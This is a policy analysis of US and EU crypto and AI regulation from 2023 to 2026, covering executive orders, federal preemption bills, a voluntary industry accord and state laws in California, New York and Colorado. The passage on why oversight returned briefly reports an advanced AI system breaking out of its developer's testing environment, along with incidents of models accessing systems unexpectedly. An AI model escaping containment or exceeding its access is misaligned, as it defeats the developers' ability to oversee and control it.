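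New York kept enforcing its own rules after the SEC pulled back. In April 2025 the state's Department of Financial Services fined Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, $40 million for weak controls against money laundering, including in its bitcoin business. The GENIUS Act will slightly reduce the state's power, because stablecoin issuers with a federal licence will not need a state one.

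### What legal form explains

The American policies that one office could issue alone were the first to be withdrawn. Biden's March 2022 executive order directing agencies to study the risks and benefits of crypto was revoked on the same day as SAB 121.

| Policy | Legal form | Outcome under Trump | Days after inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on digital assets | Executive order | Revoked | 3 |
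| SAB 121 | Staff guidance | Withdrawn | 3 |
| Case against Coinbase | Unfinished lawsuit | Dropped | 38 |
| Tax reporting for decentralised exchanges | Regulation, December 2024 | Cancelled by Congress | 80 |
| Tax reporting for exchanges that hold customers' assets | Regulation, July 2024 | Kept | – |
| Penalty against Ripple | Court judgment | Kept | – |
| BitLicense | State regulation | Kept | – |

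The order of events is what one would expect from the law, but the table overstates how much legal form mattered, because no government like Trump's has had the power to repeal the BitLicense or MiCA. Democrats have held New York's governorship since 2007, and no serious campaign to repeal MiCA followed the 2024 European elections.

Formal regulations would not have guaranteed that the SEC's policies lasted longer, either. In February 2024 the agency adopted a rule that would have made more trading firms, including some in crypto, register as dealers. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that November, while Biden was still president, and the SEC dropped its appeal under the new administration.

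Weak political support may explain both why the policies took fragile forms and why they were reversed quickly, as Foster argues about executive orders. A Senate controlled by Democrats had already voted against SAB 121.

The GENIUS Act, the new federal law, provides little evidence so far of how a statute holds up under a hostile government, because there has not been one since it passed. The industry also wanted the law, whereas companies oppose many of the safety rules that cover them. Most crypto rules protect people from losing money. Investors know when they have lost money, and they can sue or complain to a state regulator if a federal agency stops acting, while people protected by a safety rule are much less likely to notice.

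## United States federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration regulated AI mostly without Congress, as it did crypto. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and put one direct duty on AI companies. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI. Less than a year and a half later, his government was asking AI companies to submit new models for testing.

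### What became of Biden's order

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster of 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶. Developers also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and how it did in safety tests. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents collect information from industry for national defence. Republican critics said that Congress had never meant the law for this purpose.

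The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a regulation that September to make them quarterly, but it did not finish the regulation before Biden left office. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, and his officials had nothing further to repeal. Even if the department had finished the regulation in late 2024, the new Congress could have cancelled it as quickly as it cancelled the crypto tax rule.

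The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of the executive order. Commerce had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. Its staff still continued to test models for cyber and biological risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Leicht's 2024 warning that the institute was vulnerable proved only partly right, because the institute lost its name and its first director but kept its main job.

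Trump could not undo work that agencies had already finished. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due within 270 days of Biden's executive order. Much of this was guidance and research that companies could keep using, including NIST's advice on managing the risks of generative AI. Other parts were easier to change. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI, but the replacement still required agencies to have a chief AI officer and to test high-impact systems before using them. In May Trump ordered a replacement for Biden's guidance on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a pathogen.

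### The chip export rule

Biden's officials published their most ambitious AI regulation on 15 January 2025, five days before they left office. It sorted countries into three groups: eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, most other countries could import only a capped number, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and several governments that faced a cap objected strongly.

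Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

The speed is surprising for a formal regulation, since USDA took 16 years to replace its rules on GM crops. But Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's normal steps, such as advance public comment, and from most lawsuits under the act. This let Biden's officials issue the rule quickly and Trump's officials drop it just as quickly. The 2022 controls on chip sales to China lasted longer but also weakened. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip there if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

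### The effort to override state laws

With most of the federal programme gone, new AI law came mainly from the states, and opponents of regulation turned to preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition of federal broadband money. He needed a link to the budget because the Senate was considering the bill under a special procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on spending or revenue.

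Many Republican governors objected, as did state attorneys general from both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the ban. Preemption had more support than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once his compromise had collapsed, and other Republicans who would have accepted it had no reason to publicly support a measure that was going to fail. That autumn supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

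Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws. States with listed laws risked losing some broadband money. The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026.

But a president cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress had passed no AI safety statute that a state safety law could conflict with. States also kept legislating despite the threat. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models within days of the order, and Illinois legislators passed another in the spring of 2026, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

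### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Trahan's office argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make the best state requirements a national standard.

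Several safety groups opposed it anyway. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state laws only on the subjects it regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Trahan's office says this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the earlier draft. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. But the sponsors' summary lists no three-year limit, so the narrower override may be permanent.

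The duties increase with the developer's scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used, would have to publish a report on it and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to retain a government-licensed independent verifier with access to its unredacted records.

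Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A company in the top tier that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million, or about 11 per cent of the tier's $3.3 billion minimum for annual AI spending. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

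The spending tiers are a reasonable answer to the charge that safety rules create barriers to entry. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. But the bill might be less durable than it looks. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring those models back under the law. The same official would write the minimum standards and license the verifiers, and a hostile president could appoint someone who did neither. State attorneys general could still sue over violations of duties already in place.

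The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By then three senators, including Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a stronger one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

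On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stricter laws. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

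| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans and audits |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, audits, independent verifiers, emergency orders |
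| September 2026 | Senate negotiations | State AI laws, with no text published | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block releases |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | None that are stricter | Safety plans, incident reports, emergency orders |

The earliest proposals in the table would have overridden state laws and offered nothing in return. Within 18 months, legislators were proposing to regulate developers without blocking stricter state laws. Congress has passed none of these proposals. Any bill still pending in January must be reintroduced in the new Congress, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

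Democratic leaders are competing to promise federal AI rules. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the party in the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He set out the plan in reply to Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado. In his letter, Hickenlooper proposes a select committee on AI and asks colleagues to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems develop more capable AI on their own (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)).

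### The administration's voluntary system

The administration had begun restoring oversight before any of these bills appeared. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models before their release, which Fortune (2026) described as a reversal. The order revived, in a different form, part of the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Biden had required companies to report their own test results, whereas Trump invited them to let the government do the testing. EY notes that White House officials and companies had raised concerns about the order's effect on innovation. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that, under the detailed framework that followed in August, companies can submit a model up to 30 days before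 its release, and the threshold for qualifying is classified.

On 29 September, Trump signed a broader accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers subjects including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

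The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. The companies then agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement says only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date, as quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

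### Why oversight came back

The first cause was probably the models' capabilities. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners because it was so good at finding security flaws, and the June order dealt largely with cybersecurity. An administration hostile to "AI safety" could take this risk seriously as a matter of national security. CAISI had similarly survived by concentrating on security tests.

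A series of accidents followed. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers as reasons for binding federal standards. The incidents also seem to have influenced the accord, because its signatories promised controls against similar failures, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

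Public opinion must have added to the pressure. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills, so this is weak evidence of demand for safety rules. The election also came five weeks after the accord, so its result cannot have caused the accord, though Republicans could see the polls beforehand.

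A less flattering explanation is that the administration and the companies wanted to prevent legislation. Trump signed the accord less than three weeks after Reuters reported on the Senate negotiations, and Vance presented it as an alternative to regulation. The timing alone doesn't prove this motive, but the accord's terms are consistent with it. Fear of accidents explains why the government wanted auditors, but not why it left companies free to dismiss them.

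### How long the accord is likely to last

The closest precedent for Trump's accord is not encouraging. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Others joined later, and all but one of the six signatories of Trump's accord, SpaceX, had already made those promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces the text, in which the administration undertook to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. After January 2025 the White House had no interest in doing so. The commitments were not binding, so Trump never had to revoke them. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, have not signed the new accord.

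Some voluntary systems last. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, has lasted since 1979, but insurers use its grades and every nuclear company knows that an accident at one plant could close the rest. AI companies may come to see their risks as shared in the same way after a serious accident. So far the accord has no grades, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, evidently to address this problem.

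The accord could still make a later law easier to pass. A company that already pays for a safety team and an auditor would lose little if Congress required both, and it might want its competitors to pay for them too. Biden's voluntary commitments led to a binding order within about three months. But senators who dislike regulation can now argue that the companies are already doing what a law would require. ARI and its allies tried to preempt this argument by writing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

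The companies will probably meet the deadlines, since hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of their size and missing a public date set with the White House would be embarrassing. The accord will face a harder test when an auditor finds a problem that would delay a profitable model. As the accord stands, the company could release the model anyway, and the government could only try to persuade it not to.

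## State and European AI laws: vetoed, amended, delayed and kept

States kept writing AI laws while Congress and the White House argued about overriding them. Legislators in California, New York and Colorado passed major AI bills in 2024 and 2025, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Governors and legislators have since vetoed, weakened or postponed at least part of each. Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in all three states throughout, so the state cases show how much an AI law can be weakened or delayed while the party that passed it stays in power, but not how it fares when its opponents take over.

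### California's vetoed bill and its successor

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

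SB 53 leaves that decision to the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that the state must give them a way to report critical incidents. California can punish a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making false statements about catastrophic risk. It has much less power over a developer that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it.

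| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Small developers | Exempt below the cost threshold | Exempt from the main duties below $500 million in annual revenue |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Power to stop a release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None |
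| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models, attorney general | Existing emergency services office, attorney general |
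| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer that used $200 million worth of computation to train a model could have owed $20 million for a first violation that led to deaths and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation (BillTrack50). A company with billions in revenue would probably care more about the embarrassment than the fine.

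SB 1047 had prominent supporters, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill too, which Leicht thought made it easy to portray the bill's supporters as wanting to slow AI down for their own reasons. The largest developers opposed the bill, as did venture investors, several Democratic members of Congress and many academics. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto after the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9.

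Opposition to SB 53 was quieter. Business associations still objected, but Meta called the bill a positive step, and OpenAI mainly asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes in place of its own. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*).

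### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected above all to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

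Newsom did not say that the bill would protect incumbents. His objection to its thresholds conflicts with that claim, because a law that met the objection would have to cover some small developers too.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the vetoed bill and adds a revenue test, so it relies even more on size. It also takes no account of where a model is used. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto therefore apply at least as well to the law he signed a year later, which suggests that the vetoed bill's liability provisions and strict duties had troubled him more than he indicated. In his office's reply to the veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

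More charitably, the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto may have changed his mind about what a law could usefully do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds key elements of the report in SB 53. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the work on the report, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Her support for disclosure rules gave Newsom some protection against the charge that he was ignoring the industry.

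### Whether the changes answered the entry-barrier charge

SB 1047 set spending thresholds that would have exempted most start-ups. Very few spend $100 million on training a model, and a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would have taken on the bill's duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Leicht still counted "non-incumbent industry" among the bill's most determined critics.

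These critics' argument about open-weight models was better than the one about fixed costs. Many start-ups build on models that a larger company, such as Meta, has released for free. If Meta faced penalties for what strangers did with a modified model, it might stop releasing them. Start-ups would then lose an important input even though the law placed no obligations on them, so no exemption for small companies could have fixed the problem.

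SB 53 removed much of the problem by dropping the duty to prevent harm, the ban on risky releases and the shutdown requirement. It also placed lighter duties on well-funded challengers than SB 1047 would have. For example, SB 1047 would have applied in full to a start-up with $60 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, that start-up must publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about critical incidents, but it needs no safety framework.

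The price of that exemption is a gap in the law, because a company can train a very dangerous model before it sells anything.

So lawmakers partly answered the charge, though more by cutting duties for everyone than by exempting small companies. The charge also weakened as the large developers stopped fighting. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies, even though it acknowledged that SB 53 made allowances for start-ups. A critic who isn't satisfied by even a $500 million revenue threshold probably objects to any state regulation of AI development.

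### New York, Connecticut and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have stopped large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

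Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, replaced the spending test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

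A veto can thus shape laws in other states. New York's legislators had passed a bill close to the one Newsom vetoed, and their governor negotiated it down to something close to SB 53, which Newsom had signed. Companies had asked for a single standard, and SB 53 was the obvious text to copy.

Andrews (2025), in *The outlook for AI safety regulation in the US*, reports that a broad AI bill failed in Connecticut in 2024 under the threat of a veto, over the same worry about innovation that Newsom had raised. Two years later the state passed a law covering hiring tools, companion chatbots, synthetic content and frontier models. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, writes that the law takes effect in stages. From 1 October 2026, the first stage, employers must disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

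SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. A draft of SB 53 postponed them until 2030, and the final version left them out. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to undergo independent audits (NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026)). California followed with SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims. Mills adds that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures, which he expects to include outside evaluators and reports on incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

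Within two years of vetoing a bill with mandatory audits, Newsom was looking for ways to have outsiders check the same companies. This is some evidence against the fear that a weak first law blocks a stronger one, though the summer's accidents with AI agents might have led to the same result without SB 53.

### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a college place. It required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. The law was to take effect on 1 February 2026.

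Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on 17 May 2024 and immediately expressed regret. In a letter to legislators, quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He had told reporters that the long wait before the law took effect would leave time to improve it.

Industry groups also warned, in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), of harm to "Colorado businesses large and small, AI startups". The law did exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees from several duties if they only used AI systems and did not train them on their own data. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought this exemption was far too broad.

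Scherer also said the bill originated in model legislation from a company that sells HR software. The company, Workday, said it had worked with legislators in other states but not in Colorado, though it congratulated Polis on signing the bill. This is a weak case of regulatory capture. A supplier that can afford to comply with a law might well like it if smaller rivals can't, but Workday's customers would also have carried much of the burden, and nobody has shown that the company shaped the Colorado text.

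Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in an open letter to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that local companies feared "prohibitively high costs" and difficulty raising capital. Opponents could now expect a better deal if they waited, and they had almost two years to organise.

Attempts to amend or delay the law failed in the regular session of 2025. Polis then put it on the agenda of an August special session he had called mainly to repair the state budget. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. A compromise emerged on a Sunday night but collapsed the next morning over how far developers and users of AI should be liable for discrimination. According to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak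 AI law* (2025), Rodriguez said that consumer groups, unions and other businesses had come together, but "big tech" had refused to accept the liability. He settled for moving the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

Business Law Today took this as a defeat for the technology lobby because the law was "still standing", but the lobby had won another session in which to change it. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* points out that Polis had meanwhile supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. His support for preempting the law leaves it in a poor position to survive.

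### The lawsuit and the replacement

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department soon joined the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order of December 2025. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unintended disparities, while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

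Weiser, who was supposed to defend the law, agreed with xAI to suspend enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on 27 April. After two years of deadlock, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, before the 2024 law had applied to anyone. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that his first attempt had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

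The replacement drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the associated risk-management programmes. It leaves requirements for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). Developers must document what their systems are for and where they fail. Companies that use the systems must tell people so and explain any adverse decision within 30 days. The person affected can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

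In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to concentrate on developers and spare the smaller companies that merely use AI in ordinary software. They also promised to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact, and to send consumers' appeals to the attorney general. The final law does little of this. Companies that use AI still have most of the consumer-facing duties and must handle the appeals themselves, and they no longer have a general exemption for small businesses. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law applies regardless of an organisation's size and covers nonprofits too, whereas California's privacy rules on automated decisions leave out most companies with revenue below about $28 million.

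Complaints about the law's effect on small companies therefore helped to start the revision, which helped those companies by lowering the burden on everyone. However, a two-person letting agency that relies on a scoring tool to reject tenants may have new duties in 2027 that the 2024 law would have spared it. The new duties are lighter than those in the 2024 law, which may be why so few people objected. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified for the replacement (Colorado General Assembly (2026)).

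The new law applies from 1 January 2027, but Weiser can't enforce it yet because the suspension in Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement passed in that session. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Until 2030, he must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected before he sues.

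If Colorado adopts its rules on 15 December 2026, xAI files on 12 January 2027 and the court refuses the injunction on 1 March, the first punishable violation could occur on 16 March. The first lawsuit over it would normally come no earlier than mid-May 2027, three years after Polis signed the original law. If the court grants the injunction, the wait will be longer. But xAI's case may be harder to make now, because the duty that the Justice Department attacked has been removed.

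Business groups want still more time. In the cover letter to its draft rules of October 2026, the attorney general's office offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules instead.

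### The two halves of the EU AI Act

Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act have fared very differently. One covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The other covers "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, credit, education and policing. These uses overlap heavily with the decisions that Colorado regulates.

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the California threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

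The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It wanted to link the start to the completion of technical standards, with a final deadline in case the standards were late. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Monitaur, a company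 that sells AI governance software, calls the delay to December 2027 a "16-month runway" and advises insurers to use it to prepare.

The argument for delay was mostly about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind in technology partly because of its regulation, and a year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies signed a letter asking for a two-year pause. The companies included Airbus, a long-established manufacturer, and Mistral, a young AI developer trying to catch up with its American rivals. Established companies and young AI developers would have been less likely to sign the same letter if the rules had clearly favoured one group over the other.

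There was also a practical reason for the delay: the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies need to show that they comply. Enforcing the rules without those standards would have left companies to guess what was required, which is harder for companies with small legal departments.

More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package, which they considered a historic retreat on digital rights. Their best argument about the AI rules is that a temporary delay gives some systems a lasting exemption. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a private company's system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and keep using it for years without the safeguards. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time and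 encourages others to wait in future.

Legislators also used the package to tighten the Act. After public anger over sexual images of people made without their consent, they added a ban on AI systems that produce such images. They also extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, which partly addresses the worry about companies that outgrow an exemption.

In 2024 Leicht regretted that advocates of rules for general-purpose models had to help save the whole AI Act, whose other parts were unpopular with industry and the political right. He expected this association to hurt the advocates. But so far most of the pressure has been on the unpopular parts, and the general-purpose rules have come into force on time.

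### Challenges and enforcement up to December 2026

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Challenge in court | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None known | No penalty known |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | None known | Not yet possible |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Replaced before it started | xAI and the Justice Department | None |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Starts January 2027 | xAI expected to seek an injunction | Suspended |
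| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | None known | Investigations reportedly planned |
| EU high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None known | Not yet possible |

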